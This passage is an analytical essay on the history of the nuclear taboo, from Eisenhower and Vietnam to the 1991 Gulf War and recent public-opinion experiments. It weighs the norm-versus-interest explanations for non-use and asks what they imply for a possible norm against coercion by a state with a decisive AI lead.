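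Nuclear testing harmed people in countries that had no part in the arms race, which gave them a personal reason to protest. A norm against AI coercion would probably have to spread without the help of such protests, because bystanders may never feel any effect when one government privately uses an AI advantage to make another give in.

By May 1957 Dulles had conceded to the National Security Council that world opinion would not yet accept the general use of nuclear weapons in local wars. He said that if the United States used them, it would "be cast as a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier", but he still expected world opinion to change. In August 1958 Eisenhower told advisers who were enthusiastic about new tests that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons. Both men had found that the taboo constrained them, although neither had come to share it.

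Public resistance was a large part of why the attempt failed, but Eisenhower also undermined it by never using the weapons. Using them would have been the surest way to make them ordinary, but each time he had the chance, he decided that the consequences would be too serious. In every crisis he ended up treating nuclear weapons differently from other munitions, contrary to the doctrine.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958. Moscow resumed in 1961 and Washington followed, but in August 1963 the three signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Tannenwald points out that states had never before banned testing a weapon, and thinks this strengthened the sense that nuclear weapons were special. But the treaty didn't limit their use and allowed underground tests, so the arms race continued.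 It also removed the fallout that had brought many people into the antinuclear movement, which faded in the following years.

Meanwhile, newly independent countries had changed the balance of votes at the UN. In November 1961 the General Assembly declared by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, that using nuclear weapons would be a crime against mankind and civilisation. The Soviet Union voted for the resolution and the United States voted against it. The resolution was not binding, but it put the nuclear powers on the defensive. Internal documents show that American officials repeatedly felt obliged to "show progress" to the non-aligned states in later arms control talks.

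### Vietnam, 1964–1968

President Johnson said in Detroit in September 1964, "Make no mistake, there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." He was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had raised the idea on television of using small atomic weapons to defoliate Vietnam's forests. Nixon had taken the opposite position from Johnson's in his Chicago speech less than a decade earlier, but Johnson now thought that rejecting it would win votes.

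Nuclear weapons were available to the United States throughout the Vietnam War. By mid-1967 it kept about 3,200 of them on land in the Pacific region, and its main plans for war in Asia had nuclear annexes, according to Tannenwald's *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (2007). Johnson's advisers discussed nuclear weapons and threats several times but never came close to using them. Many feared that a wider war would bring in China, as in Korea, and behind it the Soviet Union. George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, both said later that they had overestimated the Chinese danger, but the fear could still have restrained them at the time.

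Moral objections were stronger than under Eisenhower. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, found using nuclear weapons largely "unthinkable", for political and moral reasons as well as military ones. Both made it known that they would never advise a president to use them first. Rusk wrote afterward that if Americans had used nuclear weapons, they would have "worn the mark of Cain for generations".

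#### The JASON study

The most careful surviving argument against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam came from four university scientists in JASON, a group that spent its summers advising the Pentagon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, one of them, the physicist Freeman Dyson, heard a well-connected official suggest in the spring of 1966 tossing in a nuclear weapon from time to time "to keep the other side guessing". In an interview with Web of Stories, Dyson remembered slightly different words and named the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who was advising Johnson. The remark frightened Dyson, and he and his colleagues responded with what he called a "hard-boiled military analysis".

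*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) set aside "political and moral judgments" almost entirely. It assessed only whether attacks on military targets in the war zone would work.

The first objection was that American forces could not find the enemy, a problem that more firepower would not solve. In war games, each nuclear strike on troops caused about a hundred casualties, but the games simulated large armies meeting in short, intense battles. In Vietnam the enemy moved in small groups under trees. In one American exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over mock military targets and spotted none of them.

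Fixed targets such as bridges and airfields were better suited to nuclear attack. Nuclear weapons could also block forest trails by knocking trees across them, but "a tree can only be blown down once", and the fallen trunks would shelter the enemy from further strikes. Dyson and colleagues guessed that after several hundred 100-kiloton explosions, 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. Replacing the existing bombing of North Vietnam's supply lines with nuclear attacks would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

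Retaliation was the larger worry, because the United States, though the stronger side, had more targets and so more to lose from a nuclear war. American forces in Vietnam were concentrated in 14 crowded bases, which together contained about 70 target areas. The North Vietnamese had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union could supply them without straining its stockpile, and guerrillas could carry small ones to the edge of a base on foot. About a hundred 10-kiloton weapons, fired together, would essentially destroy the American ability to fight. Even a few, used occasionally, would cause extremely high casualties.

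Dyson and colleagues also worried that if guerrillas obtained such weapons in Vietnam, insurgents elsewhere would want them. A few weapons could close the Panama Canal or destroy Tel Aviv. They expected nearly every country in Asia to condemn the United States for using nuclear weapons, and thought Japan might renounce its treaty obligations. They called the political effects "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic.

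#### Fracture Jaw

The study does not seem to have discouraged the commanders. In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded an American base at Khe Sanh, and Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu. Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, uses declassified cables to trace what happened next.

On 31 January a military aide at the White House suggested to General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the question of using nuclear weapons would come up if the situation at Khe Sanh became desperate. The aide wanted any plans "very very very closely held". The next day Wheeler asked the commanders in the Pacific whether the area had suitable targets. Admiral Ulysses Sharp replied that a group in Okinawa was already working on a plan, code-named Fracture Jaw. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam,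 did not think he needed nuclear weapons yet. But he wrote that if the situation changed dramatically, either nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates for employment".

Johnson had not asked for the planning. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, mentioned the danger of a nuclear request to him on 2 February without saying that planning was under way, and took the blame the next day when Johnson evidently complained. The planning continued, and on 7 February Sharp called the plan conceptually sound. Then Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said publicly that he knew of demands for nuclear weapons, and Senator William Fulbright wrote to Rusk about similar reports. Johnson was furious and sent word to stop. On 12 February Sharp told Westmoreland to end all planning and to make sure that nobody disclosed it had existed.

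Johnson was angry, but his motives are less clear. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Looked at Using Nuclear or Chemical Weapons* cites the historian Michael Beschloss, whose book brought the episode wide attention. Beschloss's explanation is prudential: Johnson did not think holding Khe Sanh was worth the risk of drawing in China. Johnson was also facing a primary challenge and a restless Senate, and he resented finding out so late what his commanders were doing.

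### How restraint became an expectation

Tannenwald argues that the taboo arose partly because campaigners turned the public against nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union and the non-aligned states attacked the weapons' legitimacy for reasons of their own. Some leaders also had personal objections. She adds that repeated non-use helped create the taboo, since leaders may hold back for any reason, including luck or a shortage of bombs, and after enough repetitions people begin to feel that they ought to hold back.

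All of this depended on people seeing nuclear weapons as distinct from other weapons. In 1948 a UN commission helped by defining "weapons of mass destruction", a category that included atomic bombs and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The definition also covered future weapons of comparable destructive effect, which might include some designed by an AI system, but it did not cover threats to use them. Truman had helped earlier by giving civilians custody of the bombs. Tannenwald suspects that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might never have developed. If she is right, the habits of whoever first holds a decisive lead in AI could matter a great deal.

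Officials in these crises gave practical reasons for restraint at least as often as moral ones. They cited dug-in troops, scarce bombs, nervous allies and Chinese intervention. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues on such grounds that material factors and worries about setting a precedent explain non-use better than an internalised taboo does. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a taboo and felt constrained by it.

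Both are partly right, because one person's moral objection can be another person's practical problem. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons, and they recorded the political damage that other people's disapproval would cause. This looks like prudence in the minutes, but the damage would have been smaller if nobody had thought nuclear weapons were wrong. The JASON study shows that a document can also hide its writers' own moral objections. The scientists wrote it because a casual remark about dropping the bomb appalled them, but they left morality out, so a historian who had only the text would conclude that they were motivated by prudence.

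What governments were willing to say in public is better evidence that something had changed. In 1955 Eisenhower and Nixon announced that they might use tactical nuclear weapons like any others. In February 1968 Johnson told reporters that, as far as he was aware, his senior advisers had never even considered using them, and his commanders hid their planning from almost everyone. If only deterrence had mattered, Johnson would have had some reason to keep Hanoi guessing. He may have been thinking mainly of the election, but that would mean he feared voters' disapproval. Paul's point that a true taboo forbids even talk of breaking it is a weaker objection to the word "taboo" for 1968 than for 1955.

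Still, none of these crises shows that moral restraint alone would have prevented nuclear use. Korea and Vietnam offered few good targets for nuclear weapons, and over Quemoy in 1958 the Soviet Union had promised to respond in kind. Dien Bien Phu comes closest to a test, since planners thought three bombs would be enough and the Viet Minh had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But Eisenhower would not intervene there with conventional weapons either. As in the monopoly years, no president had both an effective weapon and little to fear from using it, whereas a state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would have both.

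## The 1991 Gulf War and the dispute over norm or deterrence

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United States assembled a coalition to drive it out, and the UN Security Council authorised force if Iraqi troops had not left by 15 January 1991. The coalition began bombing on 17 January, launched a ground offensive on 24 February, and had retaken Kuwait by the end of the month. The United States had about 21,000 nuclear warheads when the crisis began, and Iraq had none. The Soviet Union, which had backed America's enemies in Korea and Vietnam, voted for the UN resolution. Fear of nuclear retaliation therefore cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons, which makes the war a useful test of the other explanations.

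The Gulf War is an imperfect test because the United States was never close to losing, though this was less obvious beforehand. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and experts warned of heavy American casualties, especially if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

### What American officials decided and threatened

President George H. W. Bush decided at Camp David in December 1990 that the United States would not answer an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. Tannenwald takes this from the memoirs of Bush, his national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, and Secretary of State James Baker. Scowcroft wrote that nobody at a meeting of senior officials proposed using nuclear weapons. Schwartz (1998) adds in *Miscalculated Ambiguity* that Bush's decision apparently never reached the Defense Department or the officers planning the war.

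Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, asked how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first told him, "Let's not even think about nukes." In an interview quoted by The Cipher Brief, Cheney recalled that he had to ask several times before he got an answer, which was seventeen. Powell later wrote that the resulting study confirmed any doubts he had about whether nuclear weapons were practical on a battlefield. He showed it to Cheney and then had it destroyed.

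The government still wanted Iraq to worry about retaliation. On 9 January 1991 Baker met Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, in Geneva and handed him a letter from Bush to Saddam Hussein. The letter warned of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or carried out terrorist attacks. It did not mention nuclear weapons. Aziz read it and refused to take it to Baghdad. Baker recalled telling him that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on American troops, the American people would "demand revenge, and we have the means to exact it". Baker later called this policy "calculated ambiguity".

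Tannenwald writes that American leaders knew they were bluffing. This is true of Bush and Baker if their memoirs are accurate. It is less clearly true of Cheney, who later said he had asked for the study to find out what carrying out the threat would involve.

Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and Baker believed his warning was the reason. Aziz said much the same in 1995 to Rolf Ekeus, who ran the UN inspections in Iraq. Ekeus did not believe him and thought Iraq was presenting itself as a victim to get sanctions lifted. Days before the bombing started, Iraq had moved 157 bombs filled with biological agents to airfields in the west and prepared 25 missile warheads. Ekeus thought the speed of the war had kept Iraq from using them. Schwartz adds that Iraqi troops had poor protective equipment and that the wind would have blown gas back at them. Iraqi forces also set fire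 to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, which Bush's letter had expressly warned against. The United States did nothing in response except continue the war.

Such a bluff is risky for the government that makes it. If Iraq had used gas, Bush would have had to either reverse his private decision or show future enemies that such warnings were empty. Scott Sagan calls this a commitment trap.

### Tannenwald's three effects

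Tannenwald argues that norms have three kinds of effect and finds all of them in the Gulf War. One kind, the regulative effect, constrains what people might otherwise do. One Army planner said the United States would "lose the moral high ground" if it used nuclear weapons, and officials worried that even threatening to use them could break up the coalition. William Webster, the director of the CIA, said breaking the taboo would seem so "appalling" that the government should not consider it. A norm can constrain leaders even if they do not share it. Tannenwald thinks Richard Nixon saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons in Vietnam in 1969 but held back because of the outcry he expected.

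The norm has a constitutive effect if it helps to define what a civilised state is, and leaders follow it because they think of their country as one. When someone asked John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, about tactical nuclear weapons, he reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". The French president, François Mitterrand, whose country had its own nuclear weapons, rejected their use as a resort to "barbarian methods". Neither man mentioned the consequences of using them. Tannenwald calls this kind of reasoning a "logic of appropriateness", in contrast to a "logic of consequences". Her evidence for it in this war is weak, however, because Mitterrand was speaking in public, where leaders have good reason to sound principled, and she heard of Sununu's remark in an interview with someone else.

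The nuclear taboo can have a permissive effect, making other weapons and practices look acceptable by comparison. The coalition shut down Iraq's power grid on the first night of the war. Cheney recalled in the Miller Center's *Richard B. Cheney Oral History* that this affected the water supply, the sewage system "and everything else". Tannenwald attributes large numbers of civilian deaths to the disease and shortages that followed. The coalition also used fuel-air explosives, which it had feared Iraq would use and which military officials compared to small nuclear weapons. Lawyers reviewed the targets and stopped Cheney from bombing a monument in Baghdad because it had no military purpose, but the power grid stayed on the list.

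The permissive effect is the hardest of the three to establish, because armies bombed power stations and whole cities before the nuclear taboo existed. The taboo may have reduced public scrutiny of such attacks in 1991, but it did not make them possible. Either way, the example is a problem for a norm against AI coercion, because a threat to disable a rival's power grid is one of the clearest cases such a norm would have to forbid, and the coalition treated disabling Iraq's grid as an ordinary part of war.

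### The case for self-interest

Realists have a simpler explanation, which is that the United States did not need nuclear weapons to win. *Iraq versus the United States*, a study of why Iraq challenged a nuclear power, notes that the American economy was at least fifty times larger than Iraq's and that American weapons were on average twelve years newer. The debate in Washington was about how costly victory would be. On this view, officials barely discussed nuclear weapons because they had better options. The National Academies later judged that precision-guided weapons could perform strategic missions that had once seemed to require nuclear ones, and Cheney reached the same conclusion.

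Nuclear use would also have set a damaging precedent. During the war Dan Burton, a Republican congressman, called for tactical nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. Newt Gingrich, one of his party's leaders in the House, replied that this would make such weapons look legitimate and encourage every other country to get them as fast as it could. He predicted that "our children and grandchildren are going to rue the day". One can accept Gingrich's argument without thinking that nuclear weapons are wrong, because the United States had the strongest conventional forces in the world and so had a great deal to lose if weaker countries acquired nuclear weapons.

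Sagan also puts more weight on precedent than on moral revulsion. If he is right, restraint depends on leaders continuing to expect that using nuclear weapons would do them more harm than good. It could therefore end without anyone's morals changing, for example if a leader at war faced a target that only a nuclear weapon could destroy and no longer cared about the precedent.

Tannenwald replies that although the United States had good conventional alternatives, realists still need to explain why everyone assumed that it should use those first. In the 1950s, Eisenhower's government had wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any other munitions. By 1991, even hawkish advice treated them as less acceptable than chemical weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the War and Winning the Peace in the Persian Gulf* recommended letting American commanders use chemical weapons if Iraq used them first,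 but considering nuclear retaliation only as a last resort, because of the political risks.

She also argues that the desert was well suited to small nuclear weapons, because Iraqi troops were massed away from civilians and many targets were underground. Powell's study suggests otherwise, at least for the troops. If one dispersed division required seventeen weapons, attacking the whole Republican Guard would have meant a large nuclear campaign next to Kuwait, which the coalition had come to liberate.

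Tannenwald's broader reply is better, but it does not prove that the taboo was responsible. The United States began to develop conventional alternatives in earnest under Kennedy, when the Soviet Union was becoming able to retaliate against American cities. She accepts that both deterrence and a growing taboo would predict this shift. So the conventional forces that made nuclear weapons unnecessary in 1991 may have resulted as much from the Soviet ability to retaliate as from moral disapproval.

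### Tradition and the simplest line

Paul's tradition of non-use lies between these positions. By 1991 Bush had inherited forty-five years of restraint, and he would have damaged his own reputation and his country's by ending it. He could see this without thinking nuclear weapons uniquely evil. The tradition also fits the gap between what American leaders decided and what they said. Baker hinted at a nuclear attack, which a true taboo should have made him reluctant to do but a tradition of non-use allows. But Paul expects the tradition to give way under enough pressure, and the Gulf War was a weak test of it because Bush was under very little.

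The economist Thomas Schelling explained the non-use of nuclear weapons as a form of coordination between enemies. Two countries fighting a limited war both want to keep it limited, but they can rarely negotiate the limits while fighting. They need a limit that each side can recognize and can expect the other to recognize. Schelling called this a focal point. In his best-known example, he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station.

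"No nuclear weapons" is an unusually good focal point because it is simple. A rule that allowed small nuclear weapons, or nuclear attacks on troops only, would lead to arguments about how small the weapons had to be and who counted as a soldier. Schelling knew that the smallest nuclear weapons could do less damage than a large conventional air raid. He thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons held anyway, because everyone expected everyone else to recognise it. He first made the argument in 1960 and returned to it in his Nobel lecture in 2005.

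Tannenwald recounts that in 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons scientist at the RAND Corporation, described several hypothetical nuclear weapons to planners at the State Department. One would use a nuclear explosion over the battlefield to propel metal projectiles at the enemy, causing only conventional damage to the target. With another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners were intrigued by the technology but unanimously opposed all of the weapons. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, regardless of its effects or location.

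If the planners had cared only about battlefield damage, they should have been more interested. Their reaction fits Schelling's line, but it also fits a taboo, or a fear of precedent if they thought other governments would ignore the technical distinction. The Gulf War is harder for Schelling to explain, because such a line is most stable when each side keeps to it so that the other will too, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to hold back. His explanation works for 1991 only if American leaders were thinking about later wars with other countries, which brings it close to Gingrich's argument about precedent.

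### Telling a norm from an interest

Tannenwald proposes using records of what officials said to tell the explanations apart. If material interests explain non-use, officials should discuss escalation, military usefulness and the supply of weapons. If there is a taboo, they should also refer to it as a constraint or say that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong. But she recognises that a norm at its strongest may be an assumption that nobody voices. A more effective taboo would therefore leave less evidence of this kind. Nobody suggested nuclear weapons at Scowcroft's meeting, which is what we would expect whether everyone found them unthinkable or everyone found them useless.

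Cheney's question is more informative because someone did raise the subject. Powell first responded that they should not even think about it, which sounds like a taboo, but he then had the calculation done and found the result persuasive, as a prudent planner might. He also had the study destroyed, perhaps because he feared that others would disapprove if it leaked.

Tannenwald's other measure is the burden of proof. In 1945 the few officials who doubted that the United States should use the bomb had to make their case, whereas by 1991 the few people who publicly advocated using nuclear weapons were dismissed as cranks. This is good evidence that attitudes had changed, but it does not show why, since the burden of proof would also have shifted if nuclear weapons had merely become less useful compared with the alternatives.

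The strongest evidence for a norm would be a leader who refused to use nuclear weapons when they offered a large advantage at little risk, and who accepted a serious loss as a result. The Gulf War produced no such case. The closest is a hypothetical that Schwartz quotes from the memoirs of General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces. Schwarzkopf wrote that if Iraq had begun executing American prisoners early in the crisis, he would have had little to offer "short of a nuclear strike on Baghdad". He added that he would never have recommended one and that Bush would never have approved it. In that situation there would have been no good conventional alternative, so the realist explanation is less convincing. But Schwarzkopf was writing after a victory, and an older norm against massacring civilians would be enough to rule out destroying Baghdad.

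Another test is whether leaders become more willing to use nuclear weapons as the weapons become more accurate and less destructive. They should if they are mainly weighing costs, but a taboo on the weapons themselves should hold regardless, as it did with Cohen's audience. Researchers have since varied such conditions directly in surveys and war games.

### Attackers without nuclear weapons

Paul asks why countries without nuclear weapons attack countries that have them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when it was widely believed to have a small nuclear arsenal. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, an acknowledged nuclear power, in April 1982. These attacks would have been reckless if the attackers had expected their opponents to use nuclear weapons whenever doing so was to their advantage. Paul argues that the attackers counted on their opponents' restraint.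 Tannenwald adds other examples, including China's intervention in Korea and Iraq's attacks on Israel and American forces in 1991.

But these attackers also had limited aims. Egypt wanted to retake territory in Sinai and had no realistic plan to conquer Israel, and Argentina took islands about 8,000 miles from Britain. They could have expected restraint because a nuclear response would have been out of proportion to what their opponents stood to lose. Paul's cases show that a country can start a war with a nuclear power without expecting nuclear retaliation, but not why it expects restraint.

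The Iraqi case is more revealing because American forces captured many of Saddam's records in 2003. *Iraq versus the United States* uses these records to show that Iraqi leaders took the American nuclear arsenal very seriously. They thought the United States was unlikely to use it while the war stayed limited, because the strategic harm to itself would outweigh the gains, but that the danger would grow if Iraq inflicted heavy losses on American troops. They also prepared for a possible nuclear strike. None of this suggests that they believed in an American taboo.

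Saddam was even less confident about Israel. He thought that if Arab armies without nuclear weapons fought a major war against it, Israel would threaten to use the bomb and they would have to stop. This fits an explanation based on interests, since Israel would have far more to gain from nuclear use if it might otherwise be destroyed. It doesn't quite rule out a norm against nuclear use, because many people who accept one would make an exception for a state whose survival is at stake. Saddam, who had used poison gas on Iranians and on Iraqi Kurds, may also have been a poor judge of other people's moral inhibitions.

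### What it would take to repeat the result

If Tannenwald is right, people could build a similar norm against coercion with AI by campaigning for it, and the norm could eventually restrain even a leader who did not share it. But the nuclear taboo took decades to develop, and advocates of the AI norm may have only a few years before some state has a decisive lead.

A tradition also takes time to form because it requires repeated decisions not to act. The first state to gain a decisive strategic advantage might need to use it only once, so there may be no later decision for its first one to influence.

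Schelling's explanation requires a line that rivals can recognise without discussing it, such as "no nuclear explosions". "No coercion with AI" would not meet this requirement, because governments would disagree about what counts as coercion and how much AI had contributed to the threat. A narrower rule, such as one against interfering with another state's nuclear command systems, would have a better chance because it would be easier to understand. However, it would not cover many other forms of coercion, and violations could be hard to detect.

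A state with a decisive advantage in AI would face no rival able to hit back, so deterrence would not restrain it. The other self-interested reasons for restraint in 1991 would also be weaker. Bush needed allies to provide bases and troops, but a state that could win alone would not need that help. Gingrich's worry about precedent assumed that other countries could get nuclear weapons and follow the American example. If nobody could catch up with the leading state in AI, it would have little reason to fear that others would copy what it did. The more we attribute the restraint in 1991 to self-interest, the less restraint we should expect from a dominant AI power.

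The war also shows how much coercion the nuclear taboo permits. The United States and its allies, who had an enormous technological lead, gave Iraq a deadline to leave Kuwait and attacked after it passed. This was compellence, and most governments considered it legitimate because Iraq was the aggressor and the Security Council had approved. A norm against AI coercion would have to either forbid such an ultimatum or make an exception for reversing aggression. The exception is appealing, but the leading state would want to decide for itself who the aggressor was. Requiring the Security Council's approval would formally prevent this, but the United States and China, the most likely leaders in AI, can each veto any Council attempt to enforce the rule against them.

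## What the public says about using nuclear weapons

Researchers can use surveys to ask about a kind of crisis that no American president faced between 1945 and 1991, in which nuclear weapons would be effective, the president would have little to fear from using them, and refusing would bring a serious loss. Political scientists have described such crises to thousands of ordinary people and asked what their government should do. These surveys are usually experiments in which each respondent reads one of several versions of a story, chosen at random. The versions differ in one detail, such as how many soldiers will die, so if the groups answer differently, that detail is the likely cause.

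This makes it possible to test for a taboo, which should hold however attractive the nuclear option becomes. Some people ignore any norm, so a few supporters of nuclear use are weak evidence against a taboo. A better test is how fast support grows as the benefit of nuclear use increases.

### When the nuclear weapon works better

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave American respondents a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with either a conventional or a nuclear strike, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success. When the conventional strike had the same chance, about a fifth of respondents chose the nuclear strike. Almost two-fifths chose it when the conventional strike's chance was 70 percent, and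 about half did when it was 45 percent.

Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, since they avoided them when a conventional strike would work equally well. But many supported using them when they offered a better chance of success. Press and colleagues conclude that the aversion is weak and has few features of a taboo. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Newt Gingrich had made a similar prudential argument during the Gulf War.

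More people said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it than said they preferred it. Surveys that measure only personal preference may therefore underestimate how much support a president would have after ordering a strike.

### Iranian civilians and American soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked about bombing a city, which is harder to justify than bombing a terrorist laboratory. In their scenario, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier after a dispute over sanctions and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the advance stalls. The president can continue toward Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the Iranian government into surrendering.

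The survey polled a representative sample of Americans in 2015. In the version where the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 percent preferred using it to continuing the invasion, compared with about 48 percent in the version where it would kill 2 million. More people approved of using the bomb than preferred it, at around 60 percent in both versions. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan calling the approval of 2 million deaths the study's most shocking finding. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour the bomb.

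Another group read that the air strike would use conventional weapons but still kill 100,000 people. According to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange about the study, 67 percent preferred this strike to the ground war, eleven percentage points more than preferred the nuclear strike. Because the number of deaths was the same, this difference is the study's best estimate of the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, which was real but small. The 67 percent result also suggests that most respondents had no firm objection to destroying a city by other means, which is discouraging for a norm that would have to cover attacks on power grids and water supplies.

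The result depended partly on the president's other options. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports that when one version added an equally effective diplomatic option, fewer people chose the bomb, although a large minority still did. In a real war, people usually argue about whether such an option exists.

### How many soldiers it takes

The original study fixed American losses at 20,000, so it could not show how support for a nuclear strike changes with the number of losses. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested this using the same Iranian scenario. The participants were 2,957 American adults recruited online in September and October 2024, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. They chose between continuing the ground war and launching a nuclear strike, which in most versions would prevent any further American deaths.

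When respondents were given no figure for American losses, 13.8 percent chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. This rose to 50 percent when the ground war would kill 40,000 Americans. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans.

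These figures vary more than they should if most respondents held a taboo. Still, half of the respondents rejected the smaller strike even when 40,000 soldiers' lives were at stake. Some of them may hold a taboo. Others may have objected only because the strike would kill 100,000 people to save 40,000, and would have rejected a conventional strike on the same city. The experiment had no conventional version, so its results cannot be used to separate the two groups.

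Public support is also hard to explain as a careful weighing of harms and benefits. One group read that a nuclear strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and another that it would reduce them from 8,000 to zero. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but the second was more popular. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes such results to psychic numbing, in which people feel less about each death as the number of deaths grows.

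Later in the survey, respondents could choose between both nuclear strikes and the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, total support for nuclear use rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Of these respondents, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One of them wrote, "it's kind of like a bargain." Total support barely changed among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, rising from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

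Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose the smaller strike, but among people with highly punitive attitudes the shares were almost equal, at 46.9 percent of Republicans and 46.7 percent of Democrats. But the measure of punitiveness included opinions on gun control, abortion and closing the southern border. These opinions are close to measures of party, so it is not surprising that adjusting for them removes most of the difference.

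Support for using nuclear weapons was lower in 2024 than in 2015, even though the 2024 scenario put twice as many American lives at stake. Americans may have become more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but the comparison is weak because the samples and scenarios also differed.

### What people think of Hiroshima

Polls about the 1945 bombings show a much clearer decline in support. Approval was overwhelming in 1945, but by 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of Americans considered the bombings justified. In June 2025, when Pew surveyed about 5,000 adults, only 35 percent did, while 31 percent said the bombings were not justified and 33 percent were not sure. Some of the recent drop may come from the "not sure" answer, which let people with mild opinions avoid choosing a side.

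Respondents in these polls judge a past decision without having to choose an alternative. The results therefore don't establish that the taboo has grown stronger, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that it has. Someone can regret the bombing of Hiroshima and still choose to use a nuclear weapon when the alternative is 20,000 American deaths.

The difference between men's and women's answers depends on the question. In Pew's survey, 51 percent of men and 20 percent of women thought the bombings were justified. In the Iranian scenario, women were more likely than men to choose a nuclear strike at every stated level of American losses, from 100 to 40,000. When the scenario did not mention American deaths, men were more likely to choose it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* suggests that women cared more about protecting the soldiers. If so, a general question about nuclear weapons would poorly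 predict what women would support in a war.

### Other countries

Dill, Sagan and Valentino found similar attitudes among Americans, the British, the French and Israelis in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use and the British the least, with the French and Americans about level in between. In all four countries, a majority or close to one supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, but support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. They found that categorical prohibitions, either on nuclear use or on targeting civilians, had little effect on opinion.

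Other Europeans look more cautious. Inkstick's *Left Unresolved Part II* describes a survey in which support for nuclear use did not exceed 24 percent in any of four scenarios and reached only 10 percent in two. Support was highest for a strike on Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, after Russia had used nuclear weapons on NATO troops. This caution does not necessarily come from a taboo, because respondents knew that Russia could retaliate against European cities.

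In Russia, the Levada Center, an independent pollster, has asked whether using nuclear weapons in the war in Ukraine could be justified. The share who thought so rose from 29 percent in April 2023 to 34 percent in June 2024 and 39 percent that November, when 45 percent said it could not be. Russians may not always feel free to tell a stranger what they think of the war, but the poll did ask about a war their country was actually fighting.

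Earlier surveys suggested that the nuclear taboo was strong among the Chinese public. A study summarised in National Affairs' *Trigger Warning* argues that those surveys overestimated how many people would oppose nuclear use in a real conflict. The surveys did not distinguish between people's own preference for avoiding nuclear use and their willingness to approve of it if the government decided on it. *Atomic Aversion* found a similar gap between preference and approval among Americans.

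Foreign opinion might still restrain a leader whose own public did not, as NSC 68 predicted in 1950. Joshua Schwartz (2024) tested this by asking people in the United States and India about hypothetical nuclear strikes and varying which country carried them out. He reports in Lawfare that 37 to 54 percent supported the strikes, and that support was no lower when an ally or partner attacked than when the respondents' own government did. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the respondents had little reason to fear being drawn into a nuclear war. The allies of a state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would also have little reason for this fear if its lead protected them too. Their opinion may therefore be a weaker restraint than NSC 68 predicted.

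### Do these surveys measure the taboo?

In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery argue that the wording of the Iranian experiment made people look more ruthless than they are. They repeated the version in which a city is bombed with conventional weapons, and varied how they asked about it to test whether norms and law affected the answers. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that thinking about the laws of war affected their answers. They argue that most Americans would probably oppose such a bombing in a realistic case.

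Sagan and Valentino stand by their conclusion that Americans' commitment to protecting civilians is shallow when the country has been provoked and its soldiers' lives are at stake. The two positions are closer than they sound, because many people can sincerely believe that killing civilians is wrong and still forget about it when a question mentions only soldiers and victory. Whether someone brings up the civilians therefore matters a great deal for policy.

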